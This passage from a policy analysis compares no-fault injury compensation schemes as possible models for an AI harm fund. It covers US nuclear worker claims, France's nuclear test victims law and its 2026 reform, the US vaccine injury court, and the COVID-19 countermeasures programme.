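A simplified example treats all these uncertainties as one. Worker A is a hypothetical machinist with colon cancer. The best estimate is that radiation at the plant raised his risk by 15%, so his probability of causation is 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13%, and in court he would lose. But his records have gaps, and the 0.15 could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the possible errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper 99% limit is the best estimate multiplied by that factor to the power of 2.33:

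upper limit of excess relative risk = 0.15 × 2.3^2.33 = 1.04

The probability of causation at that limit is 1.04 ÷ 2.04, or 51%. The Labor Department therefore pays Worker A, although there is a 99% chance that his true figure is 51% or less. He receives treatment for the cancer and a lump sum of $150,000, the amount listed on the website PolicyRisk.

| Worker | Best estimate of the probability of causation | Uncertainty factor | Probability at the upper 99% limit | Outcome |
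|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 2.3 | 51% | Paid |
| B | 13% | 1.8 | 37% | Refused |
| C | 23% | 1.5 | 44% | Refused |

Worker B has the same best estimate as Worker A but receives nothing because B's records are better. Worker C's cancer is nearly twice as likely as Worker A's to have come from radiation, but she also receives nothing, because officials know her dose well. This is an odd way to identify people whom radiation made ill, but it is easier to defend as a way of deciding who pays when information is missing. The government ran the plants and chose what to measure, so it bears the cost of the gaps, whereas in court the claimant would.

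A similar rule for AI would reward a developer that kept good logs and studied the harm, because better evidence would narrow the range and cut the number of doubtful claims.

The upper limit comes from a simulation with random draws, so it can shift slightly from one run to the next. A shift from 50.1% to 49.9% would lose a claimant $150,000. NIOSH's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates* describes August 2024 work on this problem and a special procedure for cases close to 50%.

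### When the records are missing

The Special Exposure Cohort covers groups of workers whose radiation doses NIOSH cannot estimate accurately enough but whose health the radiation may well have endangered. Congress named the first groups, and others have joined by petition or at NIOSH's suggestion. A member who worked at the site long enough, usually 250 working days, and then develops one of 22 listed cancers receives the full payment without any calculation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Required use of NIOSH-IREP* (2002) requires the NIOSH-IREP software for all other cancer claims.

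The cohort is an exception, but in the early 2020s about 70% of cancer awards under the part of the Act that pays lump sums came through it.

Under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, a downwinder who cannot find a lease or a school register loses the claim. A nuclear worker whose dose records are missing may still win, because the government was responsible for keeping those records, whereas the downwinder's family was responsible for keeping its own papers. An AI fund could follow the same principle. If a developer deleted or never recorded the conversations that a claimant blamed for an injury, the fund could presume that the logs would have supported the claim.

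Joining the cohort is slow, though. Nelson (2026), in *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*, counted 269 petitions by August 2026, of which 115 did not qualify for evaluation. The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, which checks NIOSH's work, was still reviewing ten petitions. The government had recently added construction subcontractors who worked at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina from 1991 to 1993 to the cohort, more than 30 years after their exposure.

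Petitioners also do much of the research themselves. For the Pinellas Plant in Florida, Denise DeGarmo gave the Board a case she had built from the National Archives, freedom-of-information requests and other public records, according to EECAP, a group that helps claimants. The burden has moved to the government only for workers whose group has already proved the records are inadequate.

### Payments, delays and checks

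By the end of July 2026 NIOSH had completed 53,209 dose reconstructions, of which 13,652 (26%) reached a 50% probability of causation, even with the 99% rule. The other 39,557 fell short, which suggests that most of those workers received doses too low to explain their cancers, unless the estimates were badly wrong. Counting the cohort, the dose calculations and the lump-sum claims for lung diseases together, the Department of Labor had approved 59,615 cases and denied 51,281, an approval rate of 54%, according to figures that probably date from 2022 or early 2023.

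The programme has cost taxpayers far more than the one for downwinders. Hanauer (2026), in *Department of Labor's Presentation*, put the total at $32.98 billion by August 2026, almost exactly half of it for medical bills. Administration is a small share of the cost. The Department of Labor's budget document, *Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act*, lists about $135 million and 410 staff for the 2026 financial year, excluding NIOSH's work, while the programme paid out $2.48 billion in the first nine months of that year.

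NIOSH aims to finish a dose reconstruction within five months of receiving all the data it needs. It had 1,593 cases at the end of July and had been returning about 370 a month to the Labor Department, so a typical case probably spends four or five months there. NIOSH also needs records from the Energy Department, which had 275 requests outstanding, nine of them for more than 60 days. Waiting times rose sharply in 2021, when NIOSH shut down its computer systems to improve security. Cold War Patriots' *Highlights from the 8/18* (2021) describes how the Labor Department kept forwarding claims that NIOSH could not open.

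The Board's contractor, SC&A, independently audits NIOSH's methods, but its reviews can take years. In August 2021 NIOSH presented an addendum to its evaluation of a petition for workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and the Board asked SC&A to check it. SC&A delivered its review in July 2025, and NIOSH replied in February 2026. The petition covers people who worked there between 1979 and 1994, so the youngest are now in their fifties.

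In the federal programme the Energy Department supplies records but does not contest claims. Under Washington State's workers' compensation law, it pays for successful claims from workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site, and can contest them. Since 2018 that law has presumed that work at Hanford caused certain cancers and respiratory illnesses. Giordano and Block (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick*, found that the department had spent almost $12 million contesting claims. It has not recommended approving any of the 102 new claims filed since 2023. It has appealed more than 20 times in the case of Lonnie Rouse, who worked at Hanford for nearly 20 years and now needs 24-hour care.

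### The Morin law and its "negligible" clause

France exploded 210 nuclear devices between 1960 and 1996, 17 in the Algerian Sahara and 193 in French Polynesia. At first, people who blamed the tests for their cancers had to either claim under workplace-illness rules that fitted them badly or prove a direct causal link to an administrative judge. The Morin law of January 2010 replaced that burden with a presumption of causation.

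A claimant had to have one of 18 listed cancers, since expanded to 23, and to have stayed near the Saharan test sites by the end of 1967 or in the affected parts of Polynesia between 1966 and 1998. In 2013 Parliament extended the area to all of Polynesia. Successful claimants receive full compensation for their losses rather than a flat sum. *Un comité de médecins pour indemniser les victimes*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that Morin had said the state would now have to prove that the illness was not linked to the tests.

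The law made an exception to the presumption if the risk from the tests could be considered "negligible", given the illness and the person's exposure. Parliament left the word to be interpreted by a compensation committee, CIVEN, which initially belonged to the defence ministry and only advised the minister. A law of December 2013 made the committee independent.

CIVEN, the French committee that decides nuclear test victims' claims, calculated each claimant's probability of causation with NIOSH-IREP, the software used for US nuclear workers' claims. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la défense nationale*, National Assembly members Le Gac and Reid Arbelot (2026) counted 1,216 decisions from 2010 to February 2017, of which 31 led to payment. CIVEN refused nearly two-thirds of the unsuccessful claims because it considered the risk negligible. The rest presumably did not meet the conditions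 on place, date or illness.

On paper, the French test was much easier to pass than the American one. A US worker's probability has to reach 50% at the upper limit, while a French claimant's only had to be more than negligible. The problem was the dose data entered into the software. France gave out fewer personal badges at the Pacific test centre after 1969, and islanders had none. A former sailor from the radiation safety service told a parliamentary inquiry that the badges could not register low doses. Many Polynesians drank rainwater from tanks, and a researcher at Inserm, the French medical research institute, estimated that officials had understated the radioactivity in that water by a factor of two to five.

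A US claimant with data this poor would have had a wide uncertainty range, or a chance of joining the cohort. In France the gaps in the data helped the state, because it could easily call an unmeasured exposure negligible. The health minister, Marisol Touraine, conceded that the law had not had the expected effect and that victims could hardly understand the method, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais nucléaires Touraine veut améliorer l'indemnisation des victimes*.

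### One millisievert

Parliament deleted the clause in February 2017. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then advised that the committee could rebut the presumption only by proving that the illness came exclusively from another cause, for instance because the person had received no radiation from the tests. Almost nobody can prove that about a cancer. Five of the committee's eight members resigned, and the committee could not examine claims for months.

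In May 2018 the reconstituted committee decided on its own authority to refuse compensation to people whose radiation dose from the tests was below 1 millisievert in a year. That is the legal limit on the public's exposure to nuclear activities. Parliament wrote the threshold into law that December. In 2020 it tried to apply the threshold to older claims, but the Constitutional Council struck that down.

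| Period | How the state could defeat the presumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to February 2017 | By showing that the risk was "negligible" | 31 payments in 1,216 decisions (3%) |
| February 2017 to May 2018 | By proving that the illness had another cause entirely | Resignations, and months without decisions |
| Since May 2018 | By showing a dose below 1 millisievert a year | 945 approvals from 2,138 files in 2018–2024 (44%) |
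| Law adopted in December 2026 | No longer possible | CIVEN expects 1,056 refused files could now succeed |

In his Senate report *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, Buffet (2026) puts the average award for 2018–2024 at €71,598 and the total by the end of 2025 at €107.6 million for 1,538 files. He also sets out the objections to the 1-millisievert threshold. Scientists know of no dose below which the risk of cancer is zero, and the threshold is a tool for managing nuclear sites, not for determining what caused an illness. The French nuclear safety authority says it cannot tell whether a given person's dose was slightly above or below the threshold. CIVEN takes its doses from tables by the CEA, the atomic energy commission that conducted the tests. Two neighbours on the same island could get opposite results, and neither could check the model that produced them.

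The state formally bore the burden of proof throughout, but it also produced the evidence. An AI law that let a developer rebut a presumption with its own analysis of its own logs would have the same weakness, unless claimants or independent experts could examine the data.

### The law of December 2026

A parliamentary inquiry reported in June 2025 that the threshold had unfairly excluded victims. Its chairman, Didier Le Gac, and its rapporteur, the Polynesian member Mereana Reid Arbelot, then introduced a bill to abolish it. Both houses passed the bill unanimously at first reading, in January and May 2026. The government then changed its position. Nicole Sanquer, another member from Polynesia, challenged the reversal in a written question, *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires*. On 1 December the government tried and failed to rewrite the bill in the Assembly, according to LCP's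 *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), and members gave it final approval.

The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition* (2026), gives claimants with a listed illness an irrebuttable presumption that the tests exposed them to radiation. For Polynesia, they must have spent at least six months there between July 1966 and the end of 1974, the years of atmospheric testing. For the later underground tests, only the two test atolls and certain monitored zones count. People whose mothers were there while pregnant also qualify. Anyone CIVEN has refused can apply again within six years, and relatives can claim for their own losses, usually within ten years of the death. The state will also repay health insurers for the cost of treating victims.

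France had recognised 1,545 people before the vote. ICAN France, a campaign group against nuclear weapons, expects that nearly 15,000 more could follow, according to LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026). Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) put the possible cost at €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years.

### The case for calculating

France's first seven years are weak evidence against individual assessment itself, because the same software has led to more than 13,000 successful claims in the United States, where records were better and a rule gave workers the benefit of the doubt. Individual assessment also helps people whom a list of diseases would exclude. For example, prostate cancer is not among the cohort's 22 cancers, so a nuclear worker with that disease can win a lump sum only through dose reconstruction.

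The stronger argument is accuracy. Inserm researchers compared 395 Polynesians who had thyroid cancer with 555 who did not. Florent de Vathaire, a member of the team, told the parliamentary inquiry that a small but significant number of cancers were attributable to the tests. The study's published conclusion, which Buffet quotes, is more cautious. The researchers found no clear association and estimated that the tests might account for 0.6% to 7.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in French Polynesia at the time.

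The 1 millisievert threshold was already generous by this standard. Studies of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors suggest that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts raises the rate of solid cancers by roughly half. If the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose, 1 millisievert in each of the nine years of atmospheric tests would raise the rate by about 0.45%. The probability of causation would be about 1 in 220 for a typical adult who just met the threshold every year, and higher for someone exposed as a child.

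The estimate of 15,000 new victims appears to come from Polynesia's health insurance fund, which counted between 13,000 and 15,000 people who have had a listed illness since 1985. If the range for thyroid cancer applied to all of these illnesses, the tests would have caused between about 80 and 1,150 of them. The true number is probably towards the lower end of that range or below it, because the thyroid is unusually sensitive to fallout. On these figures, the reform would cost at least €2 million for each person the tests made ill.

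Supporters of the reform can reply that the money compensates for more than cancers. In 1974 the army saw that the cloud from the Centaure test was heading for Tahiti but did not warn the population for two days. The new law fits that view because it compensates illnesses that match a risk the state created, and its presumption is now about exposure rather than cause. The Conseil d'État accepted this approach partly because only the state could carry out nuclear tests, which gave Parliament wide freedom to decide what the state owed. That reasoning would not extend easily to a fund that required private AI companies to pay.

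## The US vaccine injury programme: a list of presumed injuries and a special court

The nuclear schemes compensate people for harm that governments did, mostly with taxpayers' money. The US vaccine injury programme covers products that private companies sell, and a tax on those products pays for it. Some proposals for an AI fund copy it for this reason. People with a listed injury that began within a set time after vaccination don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Everyone else must prove the cause to a special court, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In return, vaccine makers are protected from most lawsuits.

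### The bargain of 1986

In the late 1970s and 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits over vaccines, many of them about the whooping-cough component of the combined vaccine DTP. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF, attributes part of the parents' alarm to sensational television programmes. Some manufacturers stopped making vaccines and the rest raised their prices, which threatened the supply. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, and the compensation programme opened in October 1988.

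Under the Act, people injured by a covered vaccine can't sue the manufacturer, or whoever gave the injection, for more than $1,000 until they have taken a claim to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The health department (HHS) defends the claim there, rather than the company. Awards come from a trust fund, which manufacturers pay for through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) is $2.25. Companies can add the tax to the price, so patients, insurers and public vaccination programmes probably bear most of it.

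A claimant who loses may reject the judgment and sue, but the grounds for suing are now narrow. Hannah Bruesewitz had her first seizures in April 1992, aged six months, within a day of a DTP dose. Her parents filed a claim in April 1995, a month after HHS had taken her condition off the list of presumed injuries. They lost, and then sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. People can still sue over a badly made batch or, with difficulty, over inadequate warnings. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept improving their vaccines as science advanced.

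The tax doesn't fill that gap, because a vaccine that injured ten times as many people would be taxed at the same rate. An AI fund financed by a flat charge per user would have the same flaw unless the charge rose with each company's record of injuries. In *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury*, the law professors Apolinsky and Van Detta (2010) complained that the federal schemes gave manufacturers virtual immunity and injured people arguably modest compensation, but they also thought ordinary lawsuits were an expensive and inconsistent way to compensate people.

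### A claim on the table

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaccine injury table*, as it stood in August 2026, lists 14 kinds of injury across 16 types of vaccine, with a time window for nearly all of them. A severe allergic reaction must begin within four hours of vaccination, and a shoulder injury from the needle within 48 hours. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, must begin 3 to 42 days after a flu vaccine.

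Suppose an electrician gets a flu vaccine on 6 October 2025. On 27 October his feet go numb, and within a week he can't walk. A hospital diagnoses Guillain-Barré, and the following May he still can't climb a ladder. His injury is now serious enough to claim for. According to *Who Can File a Petition* by HRSA, the HHS agency that administers the programme, the effects must last more than six months, lead to surgery in hospital, or cause death.

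The electrician files his medical records with the court, and HRSA's reviewers study them. The Justice Department then submits the government's position to a special master, an officer who works much like a judge but hears only vaccine cases. Because his symptoms began on day 21, the law presumes that the vaccine caused them.

The government can rebut the presumption by proving that something else probably caused the injury. Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of eligibility and compensation*, it may blame an infection, for example, but must show that the infection was principally responsible in this particular case. An unknown or hypothetical cause doesn't count. A positive test for *Campylobacter*, a food-poisoning bacterium that often triggers Guillain-Barré, could defeat the electrician's claim, but it would not be enough to show that most cases of the syndrome have nothing to do with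 vaccines.

The window also makes the presumption more accurate. About 15 people per million develop Guillain-Barré each year, so about 1.6 per million would develop it in any 40 days without a vaccine. US health officials estimate that a flu vaccine adds one or two cases per million doses. The probability that the vaccine caused a case inside the window is therefore between 1 ÷ 2.6 and 2 ÷ 3.6, or 38% to 55%. If the table accepted any case within a year of the injection, the probability would fall to between 6% and 12%. So a short window comes close to satisfying the courts' doubling test without anyone having to estimate a dose. Such a window would suit an AI injury that follows an output within hours, but not one that develops over a year of conversations.

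The law presumes that a vaccine caused an illness only if the first symptom appeared within the listed time window. Margaret Whitecotton had seizures the day after a DTP dose, but a special master found that her unusually small head had already been a sign of brain disease. In *Shalala v. Whitecotton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a symptom inside the window is not enough if others had appeared before the injection. She could still argue that the vaccine had made the illness worse.

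### A claim off the table

The electrician's colleague gets the same vaccine on the same day, but her feet go numb on 25 November. That is day 50, eight days past the table's limit, so she has to prove that the vaccine caused her illness, using the three-part test that a federal appeals court set in *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). The test requires a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a gap between injection and symptoms that fits the theory.

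She should have little trouble with the theory. Experts commonly argue that parts of the vaccine resemble parts of the nerves, so an immune response to the vaccine also attacks the nerves. To show the sequence of cause and effect, she would rely on her neurologist's notes, which ruled out a recent infection and named the vaccine as the likely trigger. Timing is her weak point, because the government's expert would reply that the extra cases in studies appear within six weeks. Special masters have tended to accept gaps of up to about eight weeks for this illness, so she has a fair chance. She might also settle for less than the electrician receives.

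In *Althen* the special master had demanded support from published medical literature. The appeal judges rejected that requirement because Congress had meant the programme to cover injuries that medicine does not yet understand well, and they wanted close calls to favour the injured person. The three parts are still much easier to prove than a lawsuit against a manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), since nobody has to show fault. The test's weakness is that an expert can construct a plausible theory for almost any illness, and the special master then has to choose between two specialists with little data on either side.

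### What happened when the list shrank and grew

The 1986 table was broader than today's. A child whose seizures began within three days of a DTP dose could qualify for "residual seizure disorder", and encephalopathy, a general term for brain dysfunction, was loosely defined. In 1995, HHS removed residual seizure disorder and tightened the definition of encephalopathy. To meet the current definition, a child younger than 18 months must have had a significantly reduced level of consciousness for at least 24 hours. Persistent crying, irritability and seizures are not enough on their own.

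Families who would once have won by relying on the table now had to hire experts and argue that the vaccine had caused the injury. The number of successful claims fell from 171 in the 1995 financial year to 52 in 2003. Some of that fall occurred because the court was finishing the last claims from people vaccinated before October 1988, who had been allowed to file until early 1991.

The narrowing had good scientific support, and later evidence strengthened it. In 2006 researchers led by the Australian neurologist Samuel Berkovic tested 14 patients whose epilepsy and brain damage had started soon after a whooping-cough vaccine. Eleven had mutations in the same gene that cause a severe form of epilepsy. The programme had therefore probably paid compensation for many genetic illnesses under the original presumption.

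In 2017 HHS widened the table again by adding shoulder injuries and Guillain-Barré after flu vaccine. KFF found that 77% of claims decided in the 2016 to 2025 financial years ended in payment, against 28% in the ten years before. This comparison exaggerates the increase, because the earlier decade includes two years when the court dismissed thousands of claims about autism. Without those two years the earlier rate is about 49%. As claims for shoulder injuries have become more common, the average award has fallen from about $1.04 million in 2010 to $138,000 in 2025.

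### Three years from a symptom nobody recognised

A claimant must file within 36 months of the first symptom. The Act has no discovery rule, so this period runs even if the claimant does not yet know that a vaccine may be the cause. Melissa Cloer, a doctor, had three hepatitis B injections in 1996 and 1997 and soon afterwards felt numbness and odd sensations in her arm. She was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in 2003, learned in 2004 that some researchers suspected a link with the vaccine, and filed in 2005. In *Cloer v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2011), the appeals court held that her time had run from 1997, so her claim had expired in 2000, three years before her diagnosis.

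The judges allowed exceptions to the filing deadline in extraordinary circumstances, such as fraud, but not for ignorance of a possible link between the vaccine and the injury. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims also refused to make an exception for children, in a ruling on twelve cases in which parents had filed late. The family of someone who dies has two years from the death to file, and no more than four years from the first symptom, a limit that works as a repose period.

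People who miss the deadline also lose their right to sue. In 2025 another appeals court ruled that claimants who had filed too late with the programme could not join lawsuits against Merck over its Gardasil vaccine, which protects against human papillomavirus (HPV).

If HHS widens the table, the U.S. Code gives people who newly qualify two years to file, provided the injury occurred no more than eight years before the change. An AI fund would need a similar rule, since its first list would almost certainly leave out injuries that researchers later confirmed. A filing deadline that ran from the first symptom would also be hard to apply to depression or dependence on a chatbot, because the start date would often be unknown.

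### Who gets the money

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* gives totals up to 1 August 2026, and KFF reports the balance of the trust fund.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Claims filed since 1988 | 30,096 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 |
| Paid | 13,310 (50%) |
| Dismissed | 13,360 (50%) |
| Awaiting a decision | about 3,400 |
| Awards to claimants | $5.02 billion |
| Payments for lawyers and costs | $650 million |
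| Trust fund, 30 September 2025 | $4.66 billion |

The two sides settled 59% of the paid claims filed from 2006 to 2024. The government conceded another 36%, and special masters or judges decided only 5% in the claimant's favour after a contest. A settlement is not a finding that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of payments is not a count of vaccine injuries. Even if every paid claim were a vaccine injury, the rate would be about two per million doses distributed.

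The programme covers lost earnings, and medical and care costs that insurance doesn't. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Neither sum has changed since 1986. Congress provided for annual increases in line with inflation, but repealed them in 1987, before the programme opened. If the sums had kept pace with inflation, both would have reached around $730,000 by 2025.

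The freeze is not due to a lack of money. In the 2025 financial year the trust fund earned $169 million in interest, more than the $131 million it received from the tax, and its balance would cover almost 15 years of spending at that year's rate. A bill last introduced in 2023 would have raised the caps, indexed them and added more special masters, but it did not advance.

Claimants' lawyers may not take a share of the award. The programme pays them separately, and it pays many lawyers whose clients lose, provided the claim was made in good faith and had a reasonable basis. The Bruesewitz family's lawyers received $126,800 for the claim the family lost. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that even a late claim like Dr Cloer's could qualify for fees. Few lawyers would accept an uncertain off-table claim if they were paid only for winning, but paying for lost claims is expensive. Lawyers' fees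 and costs made up 31% of what the fund paid to claimants and lawyers in 2025, mainly because awards have become smaller while cases still take as much work.

Congress capped the number of special masters at eight. Claims averaged 466 a year in the decade to 2014 and 1,238 a year after that, and each special master now has more than 400 claims waiting. The law allows them 240 days to decide a claim, but HRSA says the average is two to three years.

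Claimants can leave the programme once the 240 days have passed, and some lawyers now file with that in mind. One withdrew about 320 claims, many so that clients could sue Merck over Gardasil. In *Stratton*, one of those cases, the claimant blamed the vaccine for a disorder that makes the heart race on standing. The chief special master refused to pay the lawyer's fees because the claimant's records showed symptoms from before the injection and the lawyer hadn't reviewed them when he filed. Delay harms injured people, who wait years for a scheme that Congress meant to be quick, and manufacturers, who face the lawsuits it was supposed to replace.

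### The autism claims

From 2002, thousands of families filed claims that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Many relied on a theory about the MMR vaccine that had spread after a 1998 British study, which was later retracted. The special masters could not hold thousands of separate trials on the same scientific question, so they created a joint process, the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. A committee of the families' lawyers set out the theories and chose the test cases.

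The first theory was that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, weakened children's immune systems and allowed the measles virus in MMR to persist and damage the brain. The second was that thimerosal alone was to blame. Three special masters each heard one test case per theory, so that no single person's judgment would decide the matter. The families could not easily complain that the court had tested their theories on weak cases, because their own lawyers had picked them.

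The first hearing, in 2007, concerned Michelle Cedillo, a severely disabled girl from Arizona. Her family's case depended on an Irish laboratory's report of measles virus in her gut. The special master found the laboratory's results unreliable and wrote that doctors guilty of "gross medical misjudgment" had misled her parents. All three special masters rejected the first theory in February 2009 and the second in March 2010, and the families who appealed lost.

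The court dismissed more than 4,300 claims over the next two financial years, most of them about autism. The families received nothing, although the fund still paid their lawyers. Fees in dismissed cases had been about $2 million a year but totalled $28 million between 2011 and 2014, so the autism claims probably accounted for some $20 million of that. The government also had to pay its own lawyers and experts. Other claimants faced delays. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half without the autism cases.

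One child with autism, Hannah Poling, did receive compensation. She had a rare disorder of the cells' energy supply, and in 2007 HHS conceded that vaccines had aggravated it and produced an encephalopathy with features of autism. Encephalopathy was on the table, and her case shows that compensation can depend on how the table defines a single word. The government did not concede that vaccines cause autism.

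### Who controls the list

The health secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them. The secretary must first consult the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, which has at least 90 days to respond, and then give the public 180 days to comment. But the secretary appoints the commission's nine members. A court can overturn a change that is unlawful or arbitrary.

The government can use its control of the list against claimants. During the first Trump administration, HHS (2019) proposed removing shoulder injuries from the list. It adopted the change in January 2021, but the Biden administration withdrew it that April, before it took effect.

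Since 2025 the pressure has been in the other direction, towards covering more conditions. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary, called the programme a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. He wants it to cover autism, among other conditions. According to the news story *RFK Jr. is overhauling the program that helps preserve Americans' access* (2025), his adviser Drew Downing, who used to represent vaccine claimants, suggested redefining encephalopathy so that some autistic children would qualify without any mention of autism.

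The Washington Examiner opinion article *RFK Jr.’s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger* reported that Kennedy then dismissed four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the table. The commission met in December 2025 for the first time in more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Childhood Vaccine Injuries Group to Meet Under Kennedy Pressure* (2025). In comments that HRSA (2025) published, the biotechnology industry's trade body asked the commission to keep its existing principles for changing the table.

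In March 2026 the Informed Consent Action Network, an anti-vaccine group allied with Kennedy, petitioned him to add more than 300 injuries to the table. The table then had 47 entries, counting each injury once for every vaccine it applies to. The group threatened to sue if he did not start within 60 days, according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026). On the day of the deadline, scholars of public health and administrative law urged him to reject the petition, arguing in George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) that its evidence came nowhere near justifying such a change.

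Autism shows how much it could cost to list an injury without supporting evidence. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and roughly one in 31, or 116,000, is diagnosed with autism. If a new definition admitted a tenth of them at the average 2025 award of $138,000, the fund would owe $1.6 billion for each year's children, twelve times what the tax brings in. Because of the eight-year rule for new entries, it might also owe nearly $13 billion for older children, almost three times its balance. The total would probably be higher, since children who need lifelong care receive far more than the average. Unless Congress raised the tax, people with well-supported claims would have to compete for what was left.

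By August 2026, Kennedy's own research had produced nothing that linked vaccines to autism, according to Seitz and Armour (2026), *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*. That month President Trump publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and ordered changes to how children receive them. In October HHS opened a clinic for people who report illness after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

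Several scientists expect these measures to produce misleading evidence. *RFK Jr.’s single-minded focus on vaccine harms* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Elizabeth Jacobs, who said that none of them addressed cause and effect. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, predicted a series of poorly conducted studies blaming vaccines for chronic diseases. The surgeon David Gorski pointed out that HHS had announced no budget, structure or leadership for the clinic, and called it a likely sham in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)* (Gorski, 2026). The objection is that reports from people who fell ill after a vaccine can't show how many would have fallen ill without it, though better care and reporting for injured people would still be worthwhile.

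Kennedy could also weaken the scheme by having it cover fewer vaccines. In January 2026 the government stopped recommending six vaccines, including the one for flu, for all children. A court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) describes what might happen if the schedule took effect and HHS then removed flu vaccine from the table, which it may not have the power to do. People injured by that vaccine would lose access to the programme and could sue the manufacturer directly, which might still have to pay the tax. About 65% of the decided claims filed from 2006 to 2024 involved flu vaccine.

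Despite this activity, the table still listed the same 14 kinds of injury in October 2026. HHS has begun work on a separate list for COVID-19 vaccines, which belong to another programme. The long consultation and the threat of a lawsuit have so far protected the main table better than the commission could, since Kennedy chooses its members. An AI injury table would be easier to distort because it would rest on thinner evidence, and the companies paying for the fund would have strong reasons to lobby whoever wrote it. Its drafters could reduce the risk by requiring approval of each entry from a scientific body that ministers do not appoint.

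## The US programme for pandemic vaccines and treatments: most claims refused

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines can't use the vaccine court. Their claims go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for products used in public health emergencies. It is the US scheme closest to the live deployment of AI, because companies supply the products quickly and under legal protection while doctors are still learning about side effects. It is also the hardest to win money from. By June 2026 it had paid 90 of the 8,004 claims it had decided.

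### Immunity by declaration

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) followed the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters of 2001 and fears of a flu pandemic. According to KFF, Congress worried that companies would hesitate to make emergency vaccines and drugs if injured people could sue them. The Act lets the health secretary issue a declaration about a particular threat, which makes manufacturers, distributors and health workers immune from nearly all lawsuits over the products it covers. The one exception is wilful misconduct, which claimants must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

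The COVID-19 declaration took effect in February 2020. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the immunity lasts until 31 December 2029, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden HHS Extends Covid Vaccine Liability Shield Through 2029*. Congress funds the compensation from general taxation, and companies pay nothing towards it.

### One year from the injection

Suppose a student receives a COVID-19 vaccine on 3 May 2021. Three days later he develops chest pains, and he spends two nights in hospital with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. He must apply by 3 May 2022, because claims must be filed within one year of using the product. His neighbour receives the same vaccine on the same day, but she develops symptoms of nerve damage only that autumn, and no doctor connects them with the vaccine until June 2022, when it is too late to claim. Under the vaccine court's three-year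 limit, she would have had until autumn 2024.

The student applies in time to HRSA, which runs both vaccine programmes. His hospital stay helps, since only serious injuries count. Staff first check his form, the date and his medical records. If anything is missing, they write to him and he has 60 days to reply. A doctor or nurse then reviews the medical evidence, a second reviewer checks the recommendation, and HRSA's lawyers and managers make the final decision.

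HRSA has never issued an injury table for COVID-19 products, so the student must show that the vaccine directly caused his illness. The Act requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", and the timing of the symptoms is not enough by itself. KFF calls this a higher standard than the vaccine court's. The student can hire a lawyer, but the programme won't pay the fee or hold a hearing.

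A claimant who loses can ask for a review by people outside the programme, but he can't submit new documents, even if his records arrived late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation Programs for Potential COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*, the Act bars courts from reviewing these decisions.

More than 200 relatives of people who died after COVID-19 treatments tried to get round that bar by challenging what they alleged was a general HHS policy of requiring proof that a treatment was the only cause of death, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Defeats Lawsuit Over Covid-19 Injury Compensation Policy* (2026). In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because the families had not shown that HHS had adopted such a policy. Under that policy, almost none of them could have won compensation, because COVID-19 itself is an obvious possible cause of death for any patient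 treated for a severe case.

### Where the claims failed

The latest full figures are in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and run to 1 June 2026.

| Outcome | All claims | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Undecided | 6,756 | 6,745 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid so far | 90 | 60 |
| Refused: medical records missing | 3,081 | 2,944 |
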